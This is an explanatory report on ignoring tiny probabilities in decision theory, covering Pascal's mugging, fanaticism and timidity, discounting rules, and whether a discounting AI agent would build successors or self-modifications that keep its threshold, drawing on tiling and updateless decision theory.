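# Whether an AI that ignores tiny probabilities would build successors that do the same

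## Ignoring tiny probabilities, and agents that build agents

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. An agent is anything that picks among options in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm, or a computer program. An agent that follows the standard theory will pursue a large enough prize even when the chance of winning it is tiny. To avoid this, some philosophers propose that the agent treat very small probabilities as zero, and a few writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed the same for machines.

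An AI that follows a rule of ignoring tiny probabilities might write the program for a new AI system or rewrite its own, and nothing guarantees that the new program will contain the same rule. The decision theory of small probabilities and the theory of how an agent can trust the agents it creates both bear on whether it would, but the two subjects have developed mostly separately.

### Expected utility and Pascal's mugging

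The standard theory is that a rational agent maximises expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. To find the expected utility of an option X, one multiplies the utility u of each possible outcome o by its probability p and adds up the results:

EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o)

In the essay *Tiny probabilities of great value*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen imagines one charity that will certainly save one life and another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. A donor who maximises expected lives saved picks the second, which saves ten lives in expectation. Many people would agree with that choice. But the same donor would also let the one person die to support a charity with a 10^-26 chance of saving 10^27 lives, because that also saves ten lives in expectation.

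In the doctoral thesis *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), Kosonen discusses two reasons to accept the theory. One is that over a long run of gambles, the average result almost always comes close to the expected one. This reason fails when the chance of winning is so small that even a lifetime of such gambles will almost surely bring only losses, because the policy most likely to turn out best is then to refuse them all.

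The other reason is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that an agent whose preferences meet four conditions behaves as if it maximised expected utility. The agent can compare any two options (completeness). If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C (transitivity). If it prefers one option to another, it still does when each is mixed with the same third option in the same proportion (independence). No option is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it settles a comparison (continuity). An agent that departs from expected utility must violate at least one of these conditions.

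Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, named the best-known problem case "Pascal's mugging" in a 2007 blog post. In his version, according to the EA Forum's entry on the subject, a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless the victim hands over five dollars. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the case into a dialogue with exact numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet. It holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal, or one unit of utility. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) extra happy days in return. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion (10^-16), so his expected gain is 10^-16 × 10^18 = 100 units, compared with the 1 unit he would give up. Pascal has already agreed that utility adds up day by day without limit, and he hands over the wallet.

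Being more sceptical would not protect Pascal much. If he grants any fixed chance, however small, that the mugger can deliver whatever he promises, the mugger need only promise more. The problem arises even though every number in the mugging is finite, unlike in Pascal's wager, the old argument for believing in God because the reward might be infinite. The mugger does not need to claim magical powers either. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger who wants a free pint in a pub relies on realistic guesses about how an everyday act might, with minute probability, affect the future of humanity.

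Pascal's predicament is an instance of fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently greater one. More exactly: for any probability p above zero and any finite utility u, there is some utility U so large that a chance p of U, and otherwise nothing, is better than u for certain. Anyone who maximises expected utility and sets no ceiling on utility has to accept this, since any U greater than u/p will do. (A ceiling would block the step, and it is the main rival to ignoring small probabilities.)

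### The devil's 50,000 trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that alternatives to expected utility also face difficulties. In its story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999^2, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by 0.1%.

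| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 10^10 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.37 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

The customer who accepts every swap dies that same night, having given up a 99% chance of ten billion years of life, even though each swap looks like a good trade.

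One option is to refuse one of the swaps. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. It means that at some point, a slight drop in the probability of a prize matters more than any increase in its size. Another option is to accept every swap and the result, which is fanaticism (Beckstead and Thomas call it "recklessness"). The remaining option is to give up transitivity and hold that each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is no better than the first.

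A short proof shows that no other options remain. If timidity is false, then on some measure of "slight", for every slight drop in probability, some increase in the prize more than makes up for it. A finite number of slight drops leads from certainty down to any probability p above zero. So there is a chain of options, each better than the one before, that starts with a good x for certain and ends with some vast y at probability p. If betterness is transitive, the last option is better than the first, which is fanaticism. The proof doesn't assume expected utility theory, so adopting another theory of risk does not avoid the conclusion.

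An agent that ignores small probabilities is timid, and timidity has implausible consequences. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and a timid agent thinks a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives would be no better. Beckstead and Thomas change the raffle a little at a time. After the first change, 99 winning draws in 100 save 10,000 lives instead of 1,000, while the hundredth saves 999. The next change raises the large number to 100,000 and lowers the small one to 998. Each version seems plainly better than the last, because nearly every winning draw saves ten times as many lives and the rest save only one fewer. After a thousand changes, the small number has reached zero, and the raffle offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives. Yet the timid agent thinks this is no better than the original raffle. Beckstead and Thomas also show that a timid agent's choices can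 depend on how many good lives there are in galaxies it cannot affect.

None of this establishes fanaticism. Several of the principles philosophers use to argue for it contradict one another, and Kosonen's essay leaves the debate open. But on close inspection the timid alternative is no more intuitive, so anyone who defends ignoring small probabilities has to argue that fanaticism is worse.

### Rules for ignoring small probabilities

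A discounting rule is a decision rule that treats probabilities below some threshold, t, as zero. In a 1714 letter, which Beckstead and Thomas quote in translation, the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote that cases of very small probability "must be neglected and assumed to be zero". He was worried about what became known as the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays the player $2^n, where n is the number of tosses. The expected payment is (1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which is infinite. Someone who maximizes expected money would therefore pay any finite sum to play, which seems absurd.

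Kosonen's thesis traces the origins of the thresholds that later writers proposed. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 would die within the next 24 hours, which reasonable people do not worry about. Condorcet settled on 1 in 144,768, the difference between the chances that a man of 47 and a man of 37 would die on a given day. Bradley Monton, a present-day philosopher, disregards the possibility of 50 tails in a row from a fair coin, which puts the threshold at about 2^-50, or roughly one in a quadrillion. Monton thinks that everyone ought to have a threshold but may set their own. Nicholas Smith, another recent defender of discounting, holds only that it is permissible.

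These figures differ by as much as a factor of a hundred billion. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely prevent or insure against one-in-a-million risks; an agent with Buffon's threshold, or Condorcet's, would ignore all of them. Two calculations made for this report illustrate the range. If a player ignores every outcome below the threshold, the St Petersburg game is worth $13 with Buffon's figure and about $50 with Monton's. In the devil's game, an agent with Buffon's threshold accepts 9,205 trades and refuses the next one whatever the prize, while an agent with Monton's continues until about the 35,000th. Both almost certainly die that night, because an agent with a threshold still takes long shots whose probability is above it.

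There is also more than one way to treat a small probability as zero. Kosonen has an example that shows how the main ones differ. An agent chooses between options A and B, whose prizes depend on which of four states of the world occurs. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example uses an unrealistically high threshold of 3% and counts each dollar as one unit of utility.

| | State 1 (49%) | State 2 (1%) | State 3 (1%) | State 4 (49%) |
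|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Option B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B's outcome is at least as good as A's in every state and better in state 2. The principle of dominance therefore requires the agent to prefer B, and it is hard to think of a more compelling principle of choice.

Under naive discounting, the agent drops every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and then maximises expected utility as usual. Here it drops the $100 prize, which has a probability of 1% under A and 2% under B. A then has a 50% chance of $10 out of the remaining 99%, so it is worth 0.50/0.99 × $10, or $5.05. B has a 49% chance of $10 out of the remaining 98%, so it is worth $5.00. The agent therefore prefers A, which violates dominance. Raising the prize in state 2 from $10 to $100 moves 1% of probability from an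 outcome the agent counts to one it ignores, so the improvement lowers the value the agent assigns to the option.

Naive discounting also has a cruder fault. It makes an agent indifferent to a free chance of a million dollars if the chance is small enough. Using the full expected utilities to break ties would fix this, but not the choice between A and B, because those two do not tie on the naive calculation.

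A further difficulty is deciding what counts as one outcome. Ten years of happy life could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each less probable than any threshold, and an agent that counted them separately would ignore them all. Kosonen suggests grouping together all the outcomes that the agent values equally. This works in most cases, but it fails when a dart could land on any of infinitely many points, each with a different value and a probability of zero.

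State discounting drops improbable states instead of improbable outcomes. In the example, it removes states 2 and 3, which leaves A and B tied at $5.00. The full expected utilities ($6.00 for A and $6.90 for B) then break the tie in favour of B. State discounting runs into trouble when there is a third option. Suppose the threshold is 2% and a machine prints a random number from 1 to 100. Option P pays $1,000 if the number is 1 or 2 and nothing otherwise. Option Q always pays $10. Option R pays $1,000 if the number is 1 and $1 otherwise.

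- Between P and Q, the agent has to count the numbers 1 and 2 as a single state with a probability of 2%, which is just enough to keep it. P is worth $20 and beats Q.
- Between Q and R, the number 1 stands alone at 1%, so the agent drops it. Q beats R by $10 to $1.
- Between R and P, the numbers 1 and 2 lead to different comparisons, so they are separate states at 1% each, and the agent drops both. R beats P by $1 to nothing.

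These preferences are circular, so an agent that ranked three designs for a new machine this way would have no best design to build. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that the problem is general. Some lotteries consist entirely of improbable outcomes that nobody should ignore, so the discounter needs a procedure for deciding which improbable outcomes to keep. On Cibinel's account, the procedure will either lead to verdicts as fanatical as those the discounter set out to avoid or produce circular preferences.

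The most robust of the three versions is tail discounting, which Beckstead and Thomas formulate to put the idea in its strongest form. The agent orders an option's outcomes from worst to best, removes a total probability of t from each end, and rescales the rest. In the example with A and B, t is 3%. The 3% removed from the bottom of each option comes entirely from the $0 outcome. The 3% removed from the top includes each option's whole chance of $100, plus 2 percentage points of A's chance of $10 and 1 percentage point of B's. Both options are left with a 48% chance of $10 out of a total of 94%, worth $5.11 after rescaling, and the full expected utilities once again break the tie in favour of B.

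Tail discounting avoids both the violation of dominance and the circle. It still violates independence, which leaves the agent open to a money pump, a series of trades that ends in a sure loss. It also does not always protect the agent from the mugger. If the agent already gives a fair chance to an outcome as good as the mugger's promise, as a believer who expects heaven does, the promised reward no longer lies in the tail, and the agent may have to pay. So the outcomes an agent ignores depend on everything else it thinks might happen.

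In *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan proposes designing AI agents to discount tiny probabilities, so that swindlers can't steer them with absurd promises. Razdan would set the threshold for discounting no lower than the probability that the agent's own reasoning has broken down.

### Builders and successors

When an agent that ignores tiny probabilities designs another agent or modifies itself, we can call the original agent the builder and the resulting agent the successor. Most of the vocabulary for discussing the two comes from *Understanding Trust* by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025). They focus on safeguards, and argue that giving a capable AI system a desirable property at the start is not enough, because the system might later have a motive to remove it.

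An agent's policy is a complete plan that assigns an action to each possible observation, where observations include anything the agent remembers. A builder trusts a successor, in the narrow sense used here, if it would not prefer to modify the successor when given the opportunity. Trust is therefore relative to a particular set of possible modifications. A builder that can change only the successor's threshold for ignoring probabilities might be content with a successor that it would redesign from scratch if it could.

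A property tiles if an agent that has it is not motivated to remove it from its later selves or successors. The term comes from the way tiles repeat across a floor. According to Demski and colleagues, a property is unlikely to tile by itself. Any argument that a discounting rule tiles will rely on other facts about the agent, such as what it values and how it learns from evidence. Those features must also persist, or the argument stops holding after one generation.

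Demski and colleagues also treat tiling as a test of rationality. If a decision theory implies that an agent following it would do better to switch to another, the theory is inconsistent. They cite causal decision theory, under which an agent considers only what its act will cause. It fails the test in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave a smaller, visible prize untouched. A causal agent takes both, because its act can no longer change what is in the box, and so it finds the box empty. If it had anticipated the problem, it would have wanted to become a different kind of agent. If discounting agents would also build successors that do not discount, that would count against discounting even for someone who is not interested in AI.

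Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, in a 2013 paper on tiling agents, held that a builder must be able to trust a successor without predicting its particular choices. This further requirement, called the Vingean principle after the novelist Vernor Vinge, makes the question harder. The programmers of a strong chess engine, for example, cannot foresee its moves, or they would play as well as it does, but they can have good reason to think that it will try to win. Similarly, a builder that wants its successor to ignore tiny probabilities cannot check the successor's future decisions one by one. It has to reason from the successor's design, which can lead to behavior the builder did not anticipate.

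A builder that ignores probabilities below one in 10,000 might give its successor the same rule with the same threshold. It might keep the rule but raise or lower the threshold, perhaps because the successor will make many more choices than the builder does. It might leave out the threshold and create an agent that counts every probability, however small. Or it might try to copy the rule exactly and fail, because of a programming error or a training process that reproduces the rule only roughly. The successor would then behave as intended in ordinary cases but go wrong in extreme ones. This could happen even with a rule that tiles, because tiling concerns only what a builder is motivated to change. The error might go unnoticed until a decision depends on a tiny probability.

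## Why a discounting agent might copy its rule

A builder that ignores tiny probabilities also ignores them when it compares designs for a successor. If it gives no weight to a one-in-a-billion chance of paradise, it will regard a successor that would give up resources for such a chance as wasteful. A successor with the builder's own rule would avoid that waste, so copying the rule seems the natural choice.

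This argument depends on the builder and the successor agreeing about what to do when they apply the same rule at different times. With a discounting rule, they may disagree. Suppose the threshold t is 1% and a lottery has two rounds. An entrant has a 5% chance of getting through the first round, and anyone who gets through may pay $1 for a 5% chance of a vast prize. Before the first round, the chance of getting through and then winning is 5% × 5%, or 0.25%, so the agent ignores it and plans not to pay. If it gets through, its chance of winning is 5%, which is above the threshold, so it pays after all.

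The agent's change of mind is a violation of independence that occurs over time. The agent prefers a 5% chance of the prize to keeping its dollar, but its preference reverses when the same 95% chance of elimination is mixed into both options. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines an agent as dynamically inconsistent if it would sometimes strictly prefer to commit early to a different choice from the one it would make in the moment. An example is a person who decides in the evening to get up early and then hits the snooze button. According to LessWrong, a dynamically inconsistent AI system has an incentive to modify itself.

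According to *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013), the economists Epstein and Le Breton showed that the problem arises for essentially all decision rules that depart from standard Bayesian theory, not just those with thresholds. The usual response is to study "sophisticated" agents, which foresee their own later choices and plan around them. But an agent that designs its successor has a more direct remedy, which in the lottery is to build a successor that won't pay.

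So the case for copying depends on first removing the inconsistency. One way is whole-policy evaluation, in which the agent applies the threshold once, to everything it will ever do.

### Armstrong's agent

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2015) describes such an agent in a short post, *Anti-Pascaline agent*. He calls the approach unprincipled. It targets the combination of high utility and low probability, which he considers the core of the problem, rather than high utility itself.

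The agent has a utility function u and a small number ε, its threshold. It considers every policy it could follow, including policies that leave some choices to chance. For each policy M, it does the following:

1. It works out how probable each level of utility would be if it adopted M.
2. It finds an upper cut point, the lowest number m for which the probability of getting m or more is at most ε. It finds a lower cut point in the same way, as the highest number m for which the probability of getting m or less is at most ε. (If utility comes in steps, these numbers are limits that m can approach but may not reach.)
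3. It clips the utility function at the cut points. Any utility above the upper one counts as equal to it, and likewise at the bottom.
4. It takes the ordinary expected value of the clipped utility. We can call this the clipped expectation of M.

The agent then adopts the policy with the highest clipped expectation and follows it for good. Armstrong calls this single decision the "ultra-choice".

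In an example made for this report, let ε be 0.01. An agent runs a small fund, and a mugger asks it for one unit of utility and promises a billion in return. The agent thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the mugger is honest.

| State of the world | Probability | Utility if the agent declines | Utility if the agent pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0.5% | −50 | −51 |
| Flat year | 9.5% | 0 | −1 |
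| Ordinary year | 80% | 10 | 9 |
| Boom, mugger lying | 9.9% | 20 | 19 |
| Boom, mugger honest | 0.1% | 20 | 1,000,000,000 |

If the agent declines, its upper cut point is 20, because it has a 10% chance of 20 and no chance of more. Its lower cut point is 0, because the chance of anything worse is only 0.5%. The crash therefore counts as 0, and the policy is worth (0.10 × 0) + (0.80 × 10) + (0.10 × 20) = 10. If the agent pays, the cut points are −1 and 19. The billion counts as 19, and the policy is worth (0.10 × −1) + (0.80 × 9) + (0.10 × 19) = 9, so the agent declines. An expected utility maximiser would pay, since declining has an expected utility of 9.75 and paying has one of about a million. The example also shows a drawback of the rule, because the agent ignores a one-in-200 chance of a crash.

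Clipping is similar to tail discounting, but it shrinks the outermost outcomes instead of removing them. With a threshold of 3%, options A and B from the earlier comparison are each worth $5.10 under clipping and $5.11 under tail discounting. The two rules differ more when a prize's probability is close to the threshold. If the chance that the mugger is honest rises to 1.1%, tail discounting removes the first percentage point and counts only the rest, so paying is worth about one million. Clipping counts the full 1.1%, so paying is worth about 11 million, up from only 9 at a chance of exactly 1%. A builder that uses clipping will therefore be very sensitive to small errors in a successor's probabilities near ε.

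Both rules ignore only the ends of the range of outcomes. In one paper, according to an online *Summary*, Kosonen argues that tail discounting therefore doesn't ignore human extinction, since both worse and better outcomes have meaningful chances.

Choosing a whole policy also keeps an agent from ignoring small risks that add up. One reader of Armstrong's post worried that a self-driving car that ignores any risk below 0.0001 might keep overtaking into oncoming traffic and, after some 10,000 manoeuvres, have a horrific accident. This could happen if the car evaluated each manoeuvre separately. If each has an independent crash risk just under 0.0001, the chance of at least one crash in 10,000 manoeuvres is about 63%, and an agent choosing a policy for the car's whole working life would take that into account.

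Another reader suggested that the agent would always benefit from building a new version of itself with the threshold ε/2. The reply was that such a successor would take risks for higher utility that the original would refuse. In the fund example, a successor with a low enough threshold pays the mugger, and the builder values that policy at 9 instead of 10.

A deeper objection in the same discussion concerns an agent that won't give up 1 unit of utility for an ε/2 chance of an outcome with utility 4/ε. The objector argued that such an agent doesn't really value the outcome that highly, so its designer should have given the outcome a lower utility. Armstrong replied that after the ultra-choice, the agent is an ordinary expected utility maximiser for the clipped utility function, so its preferences are coherent.

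That isn't always true, so a builder can't always pass on the clipped utility function and leave out the threshold. Another example made for this report shows why. Keep ε at 0.01, and suppose policy M gives a 50% chance of 10 and otherwise 0. Its cut points are 0 and 10, and it is worth 5. Policy N gives 4.96 with probability 99% and 10 with probability 1%. Both of N's cut points are 4.96, so N is worth 4.96, and the agent chooses M. But measured with M's cut points, N is worth (0.99 × 4.96) + (0.01 × 10), or about 5.01. A successor that maximised M's clipped utility would therefore switch from M to N. To do what the builder wants, it has to either stick to M or work out cut points for each policy separately, as the builder did.

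### When a successor learns something irrelevant

A successor is usually created after its builder has made its plans, and by then it may know things the builder did not. Armstrong proves a theorem about the simplest case, in which the new information has no bearing on utility. Let X be such a fact, like the result of a coin toss that affects nothing. Suppose the builder has to design its successors before it learns X, and they will act after X is known. If only the successors' decisions matter, and not how they reach them, the builder can do no better than to make them equivalent to itself, with the same u and ε, though it may need to change how they break ties.

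Irrelevant information can make a difference to an agent that clips. Suppose a job pays 2 but carries a 1.5% chance of a disaster with utility −1,000, and ε is again 0.01. The chance of disaster is above the threshold, so taking the job is worth (0.985 × 2) − (0.015 × 1,000), or −13.03. Refusing is worth 0. But if the agent takes the job only when a fair coin lands heads, the chance of disaster falls to 0.75%. The agent then ignores it, and this policy is worth 0.4925 × 2, or 0.985. So the agent prefers tossing the coin to taking or refusing the job outright.

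Suppose a successor sees the coin land heads before it makes its ultra-choice. If it has no other source of randomness, it must choose between −13.03 and 0, and it refuses. It also refuses after tails. The builder values a pair of copies that always refuse at 0 and a successor instructed to follow the coin at 0.985, so it would not copy itself.

Armstrong avoids this result by giving the agents private randomness. A successor that has seen the public coin can toss one of its own, and it commits itself to a policy before it does so. The proof, for a fact X that is either true or false, goes as follows:

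1. Let M be the policy the builder would choose if it were going to make every decision itself. M may prescribe different actions depending on whether X is true.
2. Let Y be a private random event that M does not use and that has the same probability as X. Form a new policy M′ by exchanging the roles of X and Y, so that M′ responds to Y exactly as M responded to X.
3. Neither X nor Y affects utility. M′ therefore gives every level of utility the same probability as M does. The cut points and the clipped expectation are the same, so M′ is also a best policy.
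4. M′ does not depend on X.
5. Consider a successor that runs the builder's rule and has learned that X is true. This tells it nothing about utility, so it assigns each policy still open to it the same clipped expectation as the builder would. M′ is among the best of these policies. The same holds for a successor that has learned that X is false.
6. If both successors choose M′, then M′ is carried out whatever X turns out to be, and the builder gets the best result it could have had.

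The adjustment to tie-breaking in the last step matters because two copies can each make a choice that is best by the builder's own rule and still produce a combination that the builder thinks is half as good. Suppose the choice is between 15 for certain and a 1.5% chance of 1,000. Each has a clipped expectation of 15. If the successor takes the sure 15 when X is true and the gamble when X is false, and X has a probability of one half, then the builder sees only a 0.75% chance of 1,000. It therefore counts the 1,000 as 15, and the combination is worth about 7.6.

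The theorem gives a builder no reason to prefer a copy over another design that behaves the same way. It also covers only irrelevant information, and most of what a successor would want to know is relevant. For example, a successor that has survived the first round of the lottery has learned something highly relevant. If it makes a fresh ultra-choice with its new probabilities, it will pay the $1, contrary to its builder's plan.

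### Updateless decision theory and the first tiling theorem

One response is to have the successor judge its options by the builder's original probabilities, as in updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Demski and colleagues explain UDT with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that has seen heads can only lose by paying. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying has an expected value of (½ × $100) − (½ × $10), or $45. An updateless agent pays because it would have wanted to commit to that policy before the toss.

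Such an agent doesn't avoid information or pretend not to have it. A comment under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* describes the idea as deciding in advance whether an action should depend on a given piece of information. The version known as UDT 1.1 makes all these decisions together. From the whole set of policies, it selects the one with the highest expected utility according to the agent's initial beliefs:

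π* = the policy π that maximises E(u | the agent follows π)

(An earlier version, UDT 1.0, chooses each action separately.) Armstrong describes his agent as "UDT-ish", and its ultra-choice uses the same procedure but replaces E with clipped expectation.

Demski and colleagues prove that an agent using UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Their proof compares a policy π that involves self-modification with one that doesn't. They imagine a robot that rewires itself with a soldering iron. They replace this action with one in which the robot only pretends to use the iron, and no observer could tell the difference. They then change the rest of the policy so that the robot chooses to do whatever the new wiring would have made it do. Repeating this for every self-modifying action gives what they call the effective policy, eff(π), which has the same outward behaviour as π but contains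 no self-modification.

The theorem assumes Policy Fairness, meaning that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Under this assumption, the world may reward or punish agents for what they do, but not for how they work inside. Punishing an agent for walking east would be fair, since it could walk in another direction, but punishing it for being written in C++ instead of Python would not. The theorem needs some assumption of this sort because a world could otherwise punish every agent that leaves itself unchanged.

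For any self-modifying policy π, eff(π) contains no self-modification, so it is its own effective policy. This means π and eff(π) have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness they have the same expected utility. Therefore, for every self-modifying policy, there is an equally good one that leaves the agent unchanged.

### The same theorem with clipped expectation

Demski and colleagues consider only agents that maximise expected utility. The extension to discounting agents that follows is this report's own.

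Policy Fairness as stated is too weak for the purpose, because two policies can have the same expected utility but different clipped expectations. For example, a world might give a robot 10 units of utility for certain if it rewires itself, and a 0.1% chance of 10,000 if it only pretends to. Both policies have an expected utility of 10, so this world satisfies Policy Fairness. But when ε is 0.01, the second policy has a clipped expectation of 0, so a clipping agent would strictly prefer to rewire itself.

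The remedy is to require fairness for the whole distribution of utility:

*If eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then for every number x, the probability that u is at most x is the same under π₁ as under π₂.*

A self-modifying policy π and its counterpart eff(π) have the same effective policy, so every level of utility has the same probability under both. The cut points depend only on these probabilities, so the two policies also have the same cut points, clipped utility function and clipped expectation. An agent that maximises clipped expectation over whole policies therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

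The original motivation already supports nearly all of the stronger assumption. If the world responds only to an agent's behaviour, then two policies with the same behaviour should have the same chance of every outcome, which implies, among other things, that their expected utilities are equal.

The proof works for clipping and for any other rule that picks a best policy using only the probability of each level of utility. Those rules include tail discounting, ordinary expected utility, and even a strange rule that counts only the best one-in-a-million outcome. State discounting does not qualify, because it compares options state by state. The theorem answers the objection that a discounting agent must want to change its rule. But it gives no reason to think discounting is correct, since a fanatical agent would be equally content to keep its own rule.

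Discounting agents do give up more for this stability than expected utility maximisers. An agent's expected utility is a sum over the observations it might make, with each result weighted by the probability of that observation. As Demski and colleagues point out, an updateless agent that maximises this sum will act on new information in the ordinary way unless its choice in one case affects the others, as it does when Omega is predicting it. Clipped expectation can't be divided into separate cases like this, because the cut points depend on all the cases together. So the agent's earlier probabilities can affect its choice even without a predictor.

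In the lottery, an agent that planned before the first round must refuse to pay $1 for a 5% chance of the prize, because at the start it was likely to be eliminated. Another agent with the same utility function and threshold, switched on between the rounds with the same information, would pay. An agent that carries out an earlier plan it would not now adopt is making what philosophers call a resolute choice, which Kosonen considers as a way for discounters to escape the independence money pump. A builder may therefore have to pass on the probabilities it started with, or the plan it based on them, as well as u and ε.

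### What a builder would still be free to change

The theorem rules out a strict preference for self-modification, but an agent could still be indifferent. An indifferent agent might modify itself for no reason, or because of how it breaks ties. For an ordinary agent, the risk of a botched modification would often be reason enough not to. *Understanding Trust*, the paper that contains the theorem, leaves this risk out. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust project update*, the paper assumes that self-modifying actions have known effects and are certain to work, while a later paper, *Communication & Trust*, allows for some chance that any action will disrupt the agent's computation.

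A discounting agent might ignore the small chance that modifying itself causes a fault. Suppose it will get 10 for certain if it leaves itself alone. If it modifies itself, it has a 0.5% chance of a fault that leaves it with −1,000, and otherwise still gets 10. The expected utility of modifying itself is 4.95, so an expected utility maximiser has a reason not to. A clipping agent with ε at 0.01 counts the fault as 10, because the fault lies below the lower cut point. It therefore values both policies at 10 and no longer has that reason to leave itself alone.

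The theorem also concerns only the agent's behaviour, not the rule that produces it. In the formal model, a self-modification fixes the agent's responses to particular observations. Real agents would edit their source code, as Demski and colleagues acknowledge, and many different programs can produce the same responses. A builder could replace itself with a table that lists an action for every observation and contains no threshold. If it were certain that its successor would never meet a case in which discounting and expected utility disagree, it could install an ordinary expected utility maximiser and lose nothing by its own standards. Armstrong's theorem has the same limitation, since it assumes that only decisions matter. Neither theorem shows that the threshold itself would survive, which someone might want as a safeguard in situations the builder has not foreseen.

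Both theorems also assume that the builder can evaluate every policy in advance. With two possible actions in each of only 300 situations, there are 2^300 policies, or about 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Demski and colleagues call their result "not very satisfying" for a related reason. A single calculation chooses every action in advance, so no earlier agent has to trust a later one to make its own decisions. The theorem therefore does not meet the Vingean principle.

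Armstrong accepts that no realistic agent could examine all its policies in enough detail, so an agent with limited computing power would need a simpler approximation to his rule. He expects most of these approximations to be unstable, and thinks an agent using one would tend to change it when given the chance.

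## Why it might give successors a different threshold

Armstrong works through one such approximation in *Anti-Pascaline agent*. The builder still evaluates whole policies with its threshold ε, but its successors use per-decision evaluation. They find new cut points for every choice and ignore the choices before and after it. The builder can decide only which threshold they use.

The builder gives its successor a lower threshold than its own in some worlds, a higher one in others, and the same one in others. Armstrong grants that a lower threshold is the intuitive guess, but he proves that this doesn't hold in general. If every generation did lower it, the threshold would shrink towards zero, and the line would end in ordinary expected utility maximisers.

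### Seven worlds

The proof consists of examples in which the successor can buy coupons. A single coupon pays 1 unit of utility with a stated probability and otherwise nothing, and a double coupon pays 2. Each costs ε², so little that it only breaks ties. The table sets ε at 0.01, so a coupon costs 0.0001.

| World | Coupons the successor can buy | Overall chance of a win if it buys whatever it can | What the builder wants | Threshold the successor needs |
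|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | A single with a 0.75% chance | 0.75% | Refuse | 1% will do |
| W2 | A single with a 1.5% chance | 1.5% | Buy | 1% will do |
| W3 | Two singles, each with a 0.75% chance | 1.49% | Buy both | Below 0.75% |
| W4 | Half the time, a single with a 1.5% chance; otherwise none | 0.75% | Refuse | Above 1.5% |
| W5 | Half the time, a single with a 1.5% chance; otherwise a double with a 1.5% chance | 1.5% | Buy either | 1% will do |
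| W6 | Half the time, a single with a 0.75% chance; otherwise a double with a 1.5% chance | 1.125% | Buy either | Below 0.75% |
| W7 | Half the time, a single with a 0.75% chance; otherwise a double with a 1.05% chance | 0.9% | Refuse either | Above 1.05% |

In every world, the builder wants the successor to buy if the overall chance of a win is above 1%. In W3, two chances that are each too small to count add up to one that is large enough, but a successor with the builder's threshold would look at each coupon separately and refuse both. In W5, the prize of 2 has an overall chance of only 0.75%, so the builder counts it as a prize of 1, but the coupons are still worth buying.

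W6 is stranger because a successor that meets the single coupon has to buy it because of what it would have done if it had met the double one instead. If the successor would buy only the double coupon, the overall chance of a win is 0.75%, which the builder ignores. Being willing to buy the single coupon too adds 0.375%, which brings the total above 1%. W7 has the same form with slightly worse odds, and the builder wants the successor to buy nothing.

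The theorem shows that all three results are possible, but not how common each would be. It also assumes that the builder knows which world its successor will enter. And in some worlds, no threshold makes the successor buy what the builder wants. In an example made for this report, the successor can buy the two coupons of W3, and half the time it can also buy an expensive coupon that costs 0.1 and has a 1.5% chance of paying 100. The builder values buying just the two cheap coupons at about 0.015. It values buying everything at about −0.027, because the prize of 100 has an overall chance of only 0.75% and so counts as 1. But a successor with a threshold below 0.75% buys everything. With a threshold between 0.75% and 1.5%, it buys only the expensive coupon, and with a higher one it buys nothing. The builder's best choice is a threshold above 1.5%, even though this means giving up the cheap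 coupons.

### How news changes the odds

The successor in W3 goes wrong because it is short-sighted. If it planned its purchases together, it would buy both coupons, as the builder wants. The successor in W4 makes at most one decision, so short-sightedness can't be the problem there.

In W4, as in the earlier lottery with two rounds, the result depends on when each agent calculates the chance of a win. Before the offer, the builder puts that chance at 50% × 1.5%, or 0.75%, and ignores it. After the offer, the successor faces a 1.5% chance, which is above the threshold, so it buys.

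An exact copy of the builder that made a new ultra-choice after the offer would also buy. Armstrong's other theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only irrelevant information. The sums in W4 are trivial, but if the coupon paid a million, the successor would spend up to 15,000 on it, and the builder would consider all of it wasted.

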